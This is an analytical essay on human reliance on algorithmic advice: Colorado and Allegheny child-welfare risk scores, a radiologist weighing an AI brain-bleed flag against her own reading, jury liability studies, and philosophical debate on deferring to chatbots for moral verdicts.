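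Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. With the tool available, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). If the tool did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about one trial in 22. For comparison, children the agency placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

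Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from 0.166 per child to about 0.132, or one fewer for every 29 children. The fall was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (*p* = 0.068), with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 2 per cent to 39 per cent. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell by 60 per cent (*p* = 0.004), but Grimon and Mills had not registered that test in advance. They had registered the six hospital measures, but not how they would combine them. All six measures fell, so the evidence that the tool helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

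The teams did not investigate more families. Any reduction in injuries must therefore have come mainly from investigating different ones.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the tool, girls, Hispanic children and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. Black children did too, although that estimate is imprecise. With the tool, these gaps shrank by 55 to 82 per cent, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

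Without the tool, black children with below-median scores were 43 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared. That change is statistically significant in the main analysis, but only 170 of the children were black, and some of the groups compared may have as few as 23 children. The change is also no longer significant when the analysis also uses hospital records to identify race. The result is encouraging for a county worried about racial bias, but it is too little evidence to rely on.

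### Why the score helped

The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it, so teams did not get this result by investigating more of the children with high scores. Yet teams with the tool chose better which children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than uninvestigated children did without the tool, and investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without the tool.

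Grimon and Mills think the tool shifted the teams' attention to information the tool lacked. A score sums up a family history that someone would otherwise have to dig out of the records, which leaves more time to ask how the new allegation fits that history. In the discussion notes, teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings or custody (by 4.1 percentage points) and used words such as "new" and "prior" (by 4.3 points). The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This evidence is suggestive, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have prompted the teams to consider the family's history. If so, a cheap checklist might work as well.

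Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports similar behaviour in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. That is a fair criticism of such tools, but caseworkers could also use it to dismiss any score they dislike.

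### Risk and the benefit of intervening

A child-protection team has a good reason not to investigate families in order of their scores. Suppose the team can investigate only one of two families. The Harts score 19. Their file goes back years, a caseworker already visits them every week, and the latest call is about a missed dental appointment. The Lunds score 5. Nobody has reported them before, but a teacher says their daughter has been frightened of going home since her mother's new partner moved in.

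Suppose the Harts' child has a 20 per cent chance of serious injury in the next year without a new investigation and a 19 per cent chance with one. For the Lunds' daughter the figures are 8 and 3 per cent. What matters for the decision is

benefit of investigating = risk without an investigation − risk with one,

which is 1 percentage point for the Harts and 5 for the Lunds. The Harts' child is in more danger, but an investigator can do five times as much good at the Lunds'. Bail involves the same distinction.

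Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams were partly judging benefit in this way. Of the children with the highest scores, 30 per cent had been the subject of an investigation in the year before the report, so another might have added little. A tool could in principle predict the benefit of an investigation directly, but its developers would need to know how similar children fared with and without one. Past records have the same selective labels problem as bail records.

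No group in the trial relied on the tool alone, because the law requires investigating some allegations and forbids investigating others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They favoured the tool by assuming that children whom the team had investigated would have come to no extra harm without an investigation. Even so, teams with the tool did better than the tool alone under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps. But the two results were "statistically indistinguishable", so the estimate gives no reason to automate the decision and does not prove that the team is better. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction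 in harm to them.

### When the score is wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny County showed how staff respond to wrong scores. After the county introduced its tool, some inputs reached the model incorrectly, often as zeros, so call workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the correct data would have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the two scores using decisions made up to the end of 2017.

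The workers caught many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

They were worse at catching scores that were too high, and clearly corrected for them only in the highest band. When a score that was too high meant they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time, not far below the 66 per cent for all reports that needed approval. So the team's judgement protects a parent whose score is too high less than it protects a child whose score is too low.

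De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still consult the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. The study leaves open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An agency could find out by having new staff decide some practice cases before they see the score.

### Is it wrong not to look?

If looking at a score prevents injuries, a team that doesn't look seems to be doing something wrong. Looking takes a minute, and the team can still disregard the score. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a perfectly rational agent can never expect to do worse by considering free information before choosing. But social workers are not perfectly rational, and a score could mislead or distract them. The proof therefore cannot settle the question, and the trial is useful because it tested real teams.

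By Grimon and Mills's estimates, a team that ignores an available tool exposes each child to a slightly higher risk of injury to save a minute. A team that has heard of these results should therefore check the score. It has an excuse if the system is down or if the allegation is so grave that waiting for a score would be dangerous.

The duty falls more heavily on the agency than on the caseworker, because a caseworker cannot consult a tool the agency has not bought. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and Grimon and Mills estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the worst 1 per cent for harm. That is $14,000 per child, compared with at least $62,500 in public costs for each maltreated child. If the true effect were only a quarter as large, the tool would cost $56,000 per child, which is still less than those public costs.

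Still, this is one trial in a mostly white county with above-average incomes. The workers decided in groups, and their training included examples of when not to rely on the score. An agency that works differently has a duty to test such a tool rather than assume it will help. Withholding the scores from some households during the trial was permissible because nobody yet knew which group would do better. When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for all reports.

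The trial supports a duty to consult the score but not a duty to obey it, since the teams that prevented injuries did not obey it. Grimon and Mills also examined children who had the top score of 20 and whom the team chose not to investigate. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and about 0.1 above when they could (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). A rule requiring an investigation at 20 might have helped teams that could not see the score, but it would have added little for teams that could. Obeying the score would also mean disregarding the allegation, which the tool never receives.

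Allegheny's rule for high scores falls between the two duties, because staff may go against the score only if a supervisor agrees. This is defensible when a child's safety is at stake, but it guards only against failing to investigate when a child is in danger. It doesn't guard against needless investigations, since staff don't need a supervisor's approval to investigate a family with a score of 2.

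Consulting the score is also hard to define. A team that reads it out but would have made the same decision whatever the number was has not really consulted it. Yet an agency cannot easily check whether its staff are willing to let the score change their minds, and if it counts how often they agree with the tool, they will start to obey it.

Fear of blame could have the same effect. The American think tank FREOPP argues for predictive tools because reviews after a tragedy often turn up earlier reports, police calls and emergency visits that each looked minor at the time. That is a good reason to consult a tool that considers them together, but reviewers will also find the score in the notes. A caseworker who worries about having to explain why the team closed a report with a score of 19 may decide to investigate every report with that score. In the Colorado trial, staff faced no professional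 repercussions for ignoring the tool. An agency that makes consulting it compulsory should promise not to penalize anyone for a reasoned decision to go against a high score, and it should review needless investigations as well as missed ones.

### Poverty, consent and removal

Critics object that the records over-represent poor families. Public services keep data on the people who use them, while people who pay for private help mostly stay out of these records. De-Arteaga and colleagues note the concern that a tool could therefore disadvantage people for seeking government support. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* describes a New York City tool with 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood. The tool also uses past contact with the agency, even where the agency found no abuse, so an investigation that cleared a family can help to justify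 another one.

Supporters can reply that staff read these records anyway. In Colorado the team could already look up nearly everything the tool used, so removing the score would leave it with the same lopsided files and less time to think about them. This is a good defence of a tool that only summarises what the team would have read, but a weaker defence of one that collects data from many other services. Such a tool may not be necessary. The Colorado model used fewer kinds of data than Allegheny's but predicted slightly better (AUC 0.76 against 0.72), apparently because its developers had far more cases to train it on, so an agency should not assume that it needs a parent's mental-health records.

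Families do not consent to being scored. In medicine, a lack of consent would often be enough to rule out a practice, but requiring a parent's consent here would let the most dangerous parents opt out. The child has a claim to protection and is usually too young to consent. The agency therefore does not need permission, but it owes families other safeguards, such as a public account of the data it uses and a way to correct mistakes. Colorado's safeguards were incomplete. The list of possible inputs is public, but an agreement between the developers and the county keeps the final model's inputs secret. The county did withhold the score from investigators, so a high score was less likely to prejudice the home visit.

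Another objection is that removal is a poor measure of harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says its model estimates the probability of safety issues so serious that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. But its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". If caseworkers and judges used to remove some children too readily, a model trained on their decisions will overstate the danger to similar children today. The county should tell its staff and the public plainly whether the score predicts removal or harm.

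The Colorado data partly answer this objection. Higher scores were associated with more harm in hospital records, including within the main racial and income groups, and Grimon and Mills judged the tool by hospital visits rather than by removals. Hospital records also have gaps, since they miss children whom nobody takes to a doctor and the distress that a needless investigation causes. But the number of investigations did not rise, so the tool did not achieve its results by intruding on more families.

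### Oregon's withdrawal and the new pilots

In 2018 Oregon began using a tool modelled on Allegheny's, and in May 2022 it announced that it would stop. *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm* (Willamette Week, 2022) reported that the decision came shortly after research showed that Allegheny's tool flagged black families disproportionately. Unlike Allegheny's, Oregon's tool used only child-welfare records and included a "fairness correction" for racial bias, according to Techdirt's *Oregon State Officials Dump AI Tool Used To Initiate Child Welfare Investigations*.

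Evidence about Allegheny's scores was therefore a poor guide to Oregon's. It also didn't compare decisions made using the scores with those staff would make unaided, which is the comparison that matters most. In Colorado, teams that weren't shown the scores investigated black children much more often than other children with similar scores. Oregon had no such results to consult in 2022, however. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, objected to giving such decisions to "untested algorithms", and withdrawing an untested tool was permissible. But the state replaced it with another procedure, Structured Decision Making, which deserves the same scrutiny. Now that the Colorado results exist, a state in Oregon's position has good reason to run its own trial.

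More evidence may come from three-year pilots of predictive tools in ten jurisdictions. The federal Administration for Children and Families awarded $6 million for them in August 2026, StateScoop reported in *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Only a handful of agencies had adopted such tools by then. Alex Adams, the official in charge, said the projects would focus on "decision support, not decision making", which is how the Colorado teams used theirs. But some of the pilots concern foster placements rather than hotline calls, and the Colorado trial is little guide to those.

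The federal case for the tools also tends to confuse risk with benefit. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families suggests that flagging high-risk cases will get children who need a foster placement into one quickly. But a high score cannot show that a child would be better off in foster care, just as the Harts' score of 19 did not show that they needed another investigator. The grants require each jurisdiction to evaluate its results. The pilots that deal with hotline calls could test whether the fall in injuries holds elsewhere, and in a sample with far more than 170 black children, by randomly assigning access to the scores and tracking the children's health.

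## A radiologist who disagrees with the AI

A patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The clot-dissolving drug t-PA may save brain tissue if a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, but it will make the bleeding worse if a vessel has burst. The patient has a CT scan to find out which it is. An AI system flags the scan as showing a bleed, but the radiologist sees none.

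The Colorado social workers knew about an allegation that their score left out. Here the radiologist and the AI have examined the same image and disagree about what it shows. She has to decide what to believe and what to do, because another doctor will rely on her report when deciding whether to give the drug. She may be right to believe there is no bleed and still be wrong to sign the report without doing anything more.

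### What the flag is worth

Suppose that 10 per cent of the patients scanned in this department have a bleed. The AI flags 95 per cent of scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of scans without one (its specificity). In 10,000 scans, it flags 950 of the 1,000 with a bleed and 900 of the 9,000 without. Because bleeds are uncommon, there are almost as many false alarms as correct ones, and the chance that a flagged scan shows a bleed is 950 in 1,850, or about 51 per cent.

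The radiologist has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she will miss 95 of the 950 flagged bleeds and clear 855 of the 900 false alarms. She therefore clears 950 flagged scans, of which 95, or 10 per cent, contain a bleed. This is the same as the risk before either reading, because the AI's flag multiplies the odds of a bleed by 9.5 and her negative reading divides them by 9.5.

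She should still believe that there is no bleed, but the flag should make her much less confident. If she had cleared the scan in a department without an AI, the chance of a bleed would have been about 1.2 per cent.

Disagreements of this kind are a little less worrying in real hospitals. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova et al., 2025) examined 3,409 scans from Moscow, where radiologists could consult one of three commercial AI systems. The AI flagged 305 scans that the radiologists cleared, and 12 of them (4 per cent) showed a bleed. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou et al., 2026) compared an AI with trainee radiologists in Geneva who could not see its results. The paper's counts imply that about 6 per cent of the scans the AI flagged and the trainees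 cleared showed a bleed.

### Should the AI's verdict replace her own?

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for law and politics. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the ruling is supposed to replace their own reasons, not be weighed alongside them. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects a version for AI, which holds that when a user recognises an AI as a reliable authority on some subject, the AI's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against the conclusion.

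The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose an advisor is right in 95 cases out of 100 and you are right in 85. If you always adopt the advisor's verdict, you will be right 95 times. Going against it helps only if you are right more often than the advisor in those particular cases, and your record gives you no reason to think you are.

But the radiologist is right on more scans than the AI, 94.5 per cent against 90.5 per cent, although the AI catches more bleeds. Which of them is the authority depends on whether misses or false alarms matter more. The two readings together also contain more information than either alone. If the hospital reported a bleed only when both found one, it would be right on 98.1 per cent of scans. No hospital should adopt that rule, because it would miss 145 of every 1,000 bleeds, but its accuracy shows that a radiologist who ignored one of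 the readings would lose useful information.

A defender of preemption could reply that an authority's verdict replaces only the reasons it already takes into account. If the AI has extracted everything useful from the image, the radiologist's reading adds nothing. Whether her reading adds anything depends on how much her errors overlap with the AI's. The table compares independent errors with errors that overlap as much as possible, where she misses every bleed the AI misses and raises false alarms only where the AI does.

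| Per 10,000 scans | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a bleed | 900 scans, 855 bleeds (95%) | 1,350 scans, 900 bleeds (67%) |
| AI flags, radiologist clears | 950 scans, 95 bleeds (10%) | 500 scans, 50 bleeds (10%) |
| AI clears, radiologist finds a bleed | 450 scans, 45 bleeds (10%) | None |
| Both clear | 7,700 scans, 5 bleeds (0.06%) | 8,150 scans, 50 bleeds (0.6%) |

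The risk of a bleed when the AI flags a scan and the radiologist reads it as clear happens to be 10 per cent in both columns. It would be 5.5 per cent if only the misses overlapped and 17 per cent if only the false alarms did. Overlap has a larger effect on how reliable their agreement is. With overlapping errors, ten times as many bleeds get past both readers, and requiring both to find a bleed is no more accurate than relying on the radiologist alone.

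In Moscow the AI systems flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed. However, the experts who established the correct answers had seen both sets of results, so they too could have missed a bleed that both had missed. In Geneva the AI caught 84 per cent of bleeds overall but only 6 of the 12 that the trainees missed. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it should have caught about ten of the 12, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. The AI and the trainees both missed thin bleeds along the tentorium, a membrane inside the skull. A hospital should therefore expect its radiologists and the AI to miss some of the same bleeds, and should not treat their agreement as proof that they are right.

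### Weighing the flag with everything else

Lange accepts that an AI can be an authority but argues that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine. First, an authority may not have taken into account everything the user knows, and a user impressed by an AI's record will tend to assume it has. Second, people can become stuck with bad authorities, and an AI gives fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation or incoherence. Third, a doctor who gives up her own reasons for an opaque AI's verdict gets no reasons in return.

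The objection about missing evidence matters most here, because the radiologist may have last year's scan showing the same bright spot. The point about hesitation is less convincing, since a detection system can report a probability along with its flag, as at least one of the Moscow systems did.

Lange proposes a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason that the user adds to the others. By default the user should defer to a recognised authority, but there are four exceptions, and each could arise in radiology:

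- The case may fall outside the domain for which the AI has proved reliable, for example because the patient has just had brain surgery.
- The AI may have a known weakness, such as mistaking calcium deposits for blood.
- A comparably reliable authority, such as a specialist in brain imaging, may disagree with it.
- The user may have evidence that the AI probably did not consider, such as the old scan.

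The general view is more convincing than this rule. A trained radiologist is herself a comparably reliable authority, so the third exception would seem to apply every time she disagreed with the AI, and the default would have no effect. The rule also covers only whether she should defer, when she usually needs to know how far the flag should change her mind. If she knows the error rates, she can work that out with the calculation above.

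*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that they lack. A person who uses an AI well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which may be an expert. That may be right about the word "expert", but it doesn't make the AI's flag worth less as evidence. People are right to respond to a smoke alarm even though it understands nothing about fire. The lack of understanding matters more after the AI has flagged the scan, because the radiologist cannot discuss the scan with an image classifier and only she can answer for the report.

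Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, concludes that a medical AI is not the doctor's superior, inferior or peer. On Adam Elga's equal-weight view, people should give a peer's assessment the same weight as their own. Elga counts an advisor as a superior if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right when the two disagree. In the example, because most patients have no bleed, the AI is right 10 per cent of the time when it flags a scan that the radiologist clears, and 90 per cent of the time when she finds a bleed and it does not. By Elga's test, it is her inferior in the first kind of disagreement and her superior in the second, so no single label fits it.

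Hirmiz calls the AI an "epistemic nudge". Its disagreement gives the doctor a reason to reassess, and a doctor who ignores the disagreement bears more responsibility if the diagnosis is wrong. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open how much effort the doctor should put into reassessing.

### When she owes the patient a second look

Suppose a colleague who read the scan would catch half of the bleeds she had missed. Since one in ten of these scans contains a bleed, one second look in twenty would find it. The second look is worthwhile if

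0.10 × 0.5 × harm of a missed bleed > cost of a second look,

which means that a missed bleed must be more than 20 times as bad as the cost of looking again. For a patient who is about to receive t-PA, it clearly is. The cost is a few minutes of a colleague's time and a short delay, while a miss could mean irreversible brain damage. The delay still matters, because a patient with a clot loses brain tissue while waiting, so the hospital should have someone available immediately.

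The Moscow figures also support a second look. Checking all 305 disputed scans would have taken about 25 checks for each bleed. At five minutes a check, that would be a little over two hours per bleed, although most of these bleeds were small and some might not have changed the treatment. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest that radiologists could check the AI's positive results at the end of a shift to avoid constant interruptions. That may suit a patient under observation, but it is too late for one about to receive t-PA.

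A colleague is a better choice for a second reading than the same radiologist, who is likely to repeat any mistake she made. If the colleague were as accurate as she is and made independent errors, a second clear reading would lower the probability of a bleed from 10 to 1.2 per cent, while a reading that found a bleed would raise it to 67 per cent. Kempt and Nagel, whom Lange cites, also argue for a human second opinion when a doctor and an AI disagree.

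### How doctors respond to AI advice

These calculations assume that the radiologist reads the scan independently, but a flag can influence what she sees. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms in twenty scans, with and without an AI. When they used the AI, they had to look at its marks before the original images. Where the AI had wrongly marked a normal vessel, the three least experienced readers were sure it was normal in 23 per cent of readings, compared with 63 per cent without the AI. The three most experienced readers were sure in 63 per cent of readings either way. But the least experienced readers also found every aneurysm with the AI, and only 69 per cent without it.

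In an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was wrong, compared with 82.3 per cent when it was correct. The experimenters had invented the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the result shows how far trust can mislead people rather than how often it does in practice.

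Two recent studies of pathologists had different results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and replaced 38 correct answers with wrong ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy rose with AI, and its errors misled pathologists in only 0.2 per cent of observations.

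Whether the AI's advice helps depends partly on how often it is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that readers of X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those figures held generally, the advice would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 26 per cent of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). For students the threshold would be 42 per cent, because wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 9.6 points and correct advice raised it by only 13.0.

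Even when an AI's advice improves, a doctor working with it does not always do better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, had a median score of 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for doctors without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI whether it gave the first or second opinion, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

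With brain scans, by contrast, a human reader is still worth having, at least with the systems researchers have tested, though newer ones may change that. In Moscow, radiologists who had the AI's help caught 98.9 per cent of bleeds and raised 4 false alarms, while the AI alone caught 95.9 per cent and raised 293. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, junior radiologists and the AI together did better than either alone.

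With so many false alarms, radiologists may come to trust such a system too little. For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to a bleed detector in their routine work. Only 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 4 said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had cleared it. Their distrust is mostly justified, since 96 per cent of the disputed flags in Moscow were false. But the radiologists there missed 12 bleeds that the AI had flagged for them, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues could not say why the radiologists had not used the results.

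### How mock jurors assign fault

If a missed bleed leads to a lawsuit in the United States, lay jurors may have to decide whether the radiologist was at fault. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge doctors who receive AI advice. They gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

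Doctors who accepted standard advice scored 5.77 and those who rejected it 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting 4.55, so giving the standard dose against the AI's advice offered no protection. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) and found a smaller effect. Among Americans, accepting standard advice scored 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. German doctors, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on, gave 6.03 and 5.31. But in both studies, doctors who rejected standard advice also gave unusual treatment, so their lower scores are not purely a penalty for disagreeing with an AI.

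Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied the radiologist's case in a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, with more than 1,300 participants. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, gives the results for a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

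In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, 2026), the team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged the radiologist. The 282 participants read about a stroke patient who received t-PA and suffered brain damage after a radiologist dismissed the AI's correct flag. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. In the single-reading version, 74.7 per cent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 52.9 per cent in the two-reading version. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist with no AI.

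### Real fault or defensive medicine?

Some of this harshness is reasonable. A flag that raises the estimated risk of a bleed from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent is a warning, and a person who receives a warning has to do more than they otherwise would. A radiologist who dismisses it at a glance and lets the patient receive t-PA is at fault even if the scan turns out to be clear.

But the mock jurors heard only about a flag that was correct. Among the disputed flags in Moscow, false ones outnumbered correct ones by 24 to 1. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and the effect of disclosing error rates suggests that the jurors were trying to judge the radiologist fairly but lacked a fact they needed. When the AI has flagged a scan, jurors need to know the share of its flags that are false, which is 49 per cent in the worked example. A lawyer who told them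 only that the AI catches 95 per cent of bleeds would mislead them.

The effect of reading twice is harder to interpret, since the radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports a suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologist in the story disagreed with the AI. Perhaps participants thought that two readings showed more care. They often do, but a radiologist who has already decided that there is no bleed may look again only to confirm it. A hospital can check whether second readings protect patients, and not only the hospital, by counting how often they change the result.

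The bigger danger is that radiologists will go along with flags they believe are false. Grayson Baird, a co-author quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." About a third of the radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. Two readers in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

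In the worked example, a radiologist who accepted every flag she disagreed with would catch 95 more bleeds but wrongly report bleeds in 855 other patients. Some of those 855 would have clots and might lose their chance of treatment. None of these experiments asked people to judge a radiologist who followed a false flag and left a clot untreated, so the results measure blame for only one of the two mistakes and are a poor guide to what radiologists should do.

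### What the radiologist and the hospital should do

The radiologist should read the scan and record a provisional finding before she sees the AI's result. This keeps her reading independent, which makes it useful as a check. Experimental support for this order is mixed. In the legal experiments mentioned earlier, people resisted wrong advice better if they had given their own verdict first, but Everett and colleagues found benefits in either order. There can also be good reasons to give up some independence. A system that moves flagged scans to the front of the queue reveals its answer, but the minutes saved may matter more than the independence lost.

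If she still disagrees after looking again, she should write down why. "Calcium deposit, unchanged since last year" is a reason, while "AI false positive" only repeats that she disagrees. Having to give a reason may show her that she doesn't have one, and it lets a later reviewer judge her by what she knew at the time. She should also tell the emergency doctor about the disagreement before the patient gets t-PA, since a 10 per cent chance of a bleed could change whether to give it.

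She also needs to know the error rates of the system she uses. One of the Moscow systems raised false alarms on 24.6 per cent of clear scans and another on 7.7 per cent. If 10 per cent of patients had a bleed, a flagged scan would have a 31 per cent chance of showing one with the first system and a 57 per cent chance with the second. A radiologist cannot collect such figures alone, so the hospital must collect them and update them when the software changes. The most useful figure would be how often scans that the AI flagged and a radiologist cleared did contain a bleed. The hospital can learn this only by having someone check those scans afterwards.

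## A person who asks a chatbot what is right

Moral questions can't be checked the way a hospital can recheck a disputed brain scan to find out who was right. A man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers he could get $300 for it online. He asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells him to keep his promise. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave several hundred people this dilemma along with AI-written advice.

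The man is the decision-maker and his uncle is the decision-subject. The recommendation is a moral verdict, not a fact or a forecast for the man to combine with his own values. If he accepts it because the chatbot produced it, he is deferring on a moral question, whereas accepting the chatbot's estimate of what used laptops sell for would be deferring on a factual one. Few philosophers object to "impure" deference, in which someone forms a moral belief on an advisor's word only because the advisor knows more of the facts.

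### Physics and morality

Few people can check a physicist's claim that there are more than four phases of matter, and nobody thinks less of them for believing it. But many philosophers think something has gone wrong if a person believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend or an ethics professor said so. As Fileva (2022) puts it in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", so it needs a special reason, whereas deference about ordinary facts does not. For example, you may let a friend work out the tip merely to save effort, but you should at least try to work out for yourself whether a war is just.

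One explanation is that there are no moral experts, or no way to recognise them. Fileva doubts this, since most of us know someone wiser than we are about some part of life. McShane (2019) also argues, in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, that moral testimony can justify a belief in the same way as any other testimony. Most critics of moral deference, known as pessimists, therefore object instead that deferring is a bad way to settle a moral question even when the advisor is reliable.

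Alison Hills argues that a person who takes a moral verdict on trust may know that an act is wrong without understanding why. Someone who understands why can judge new cases and justify the decision to other people. Suppose the man learns only that he should sell to his uncle, and next month he discovers that a cousin to whom he has promised his bicycle is a dealer who plans to resell it. The earlier verdict will give him little help. He could ask the chatbot again, but first he has to notice that the new case raises a moral question. But a chatbot will explain its verdict at any length, which many human authorities will not. Hills's argument therefore counts more against accepting verdicts without explanations than against consulting chatbots.

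Robert Howell objects that virtue takes practice, which people miss when they defer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare this to skipping leg day at the gym. One missed day does no harm, but a habit can, and a chatbot that answers instantly at any hour makes the habit easy to form. They warn of "moral deskilling", by analogy with drivers who lose their sense of direction by relying on GPS. Whether moral judgement weakens in the same way is an open question.

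Roger Crisp appeals to practical wisdom, the ability of a fully virtuous person to grasp moral principles and see how they apply to a particular case. Accepting someone else's verdict does not exercise that ability. Fileva replies that a method can fall short of the ideal without being wrong to use. People often trust a gut feeling they cannot explain, for example about when it is permissible to kill one person to save five, and few philosophers object. The same reply works against Hills. It is convincing for a single decision, since a man who gives his uncle the promised laptop on a chatbot's advice has still kept his promise, even if he has shown no great wisdom.

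Fileva's own explanation is that working out what is right is a shared job. Everyone has a duty to take part, much as citizens have a duty to take part in politics, and a community that consults everyone's conscience is more likely to find the truth. This argument is stronger against a chatbot than against a village priest, because millions of people may consult the same chatbot. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet illustrates how deference can be good for each person but bad for the group. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the verdict of one advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. The loss would be smaller in practice, because real people influence one another.

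### Reasons to defer

David Enoch defends moral deference by appealing to risk. When much is at stake, he argues, getting the answer right may matter more than the drawbacks of deferring. If the man has good grounds to think that an advisor judges such matters better than he does, but ignores the advice so that he can think for himself, he puts his uncle at risk for the sake of his own moral education.

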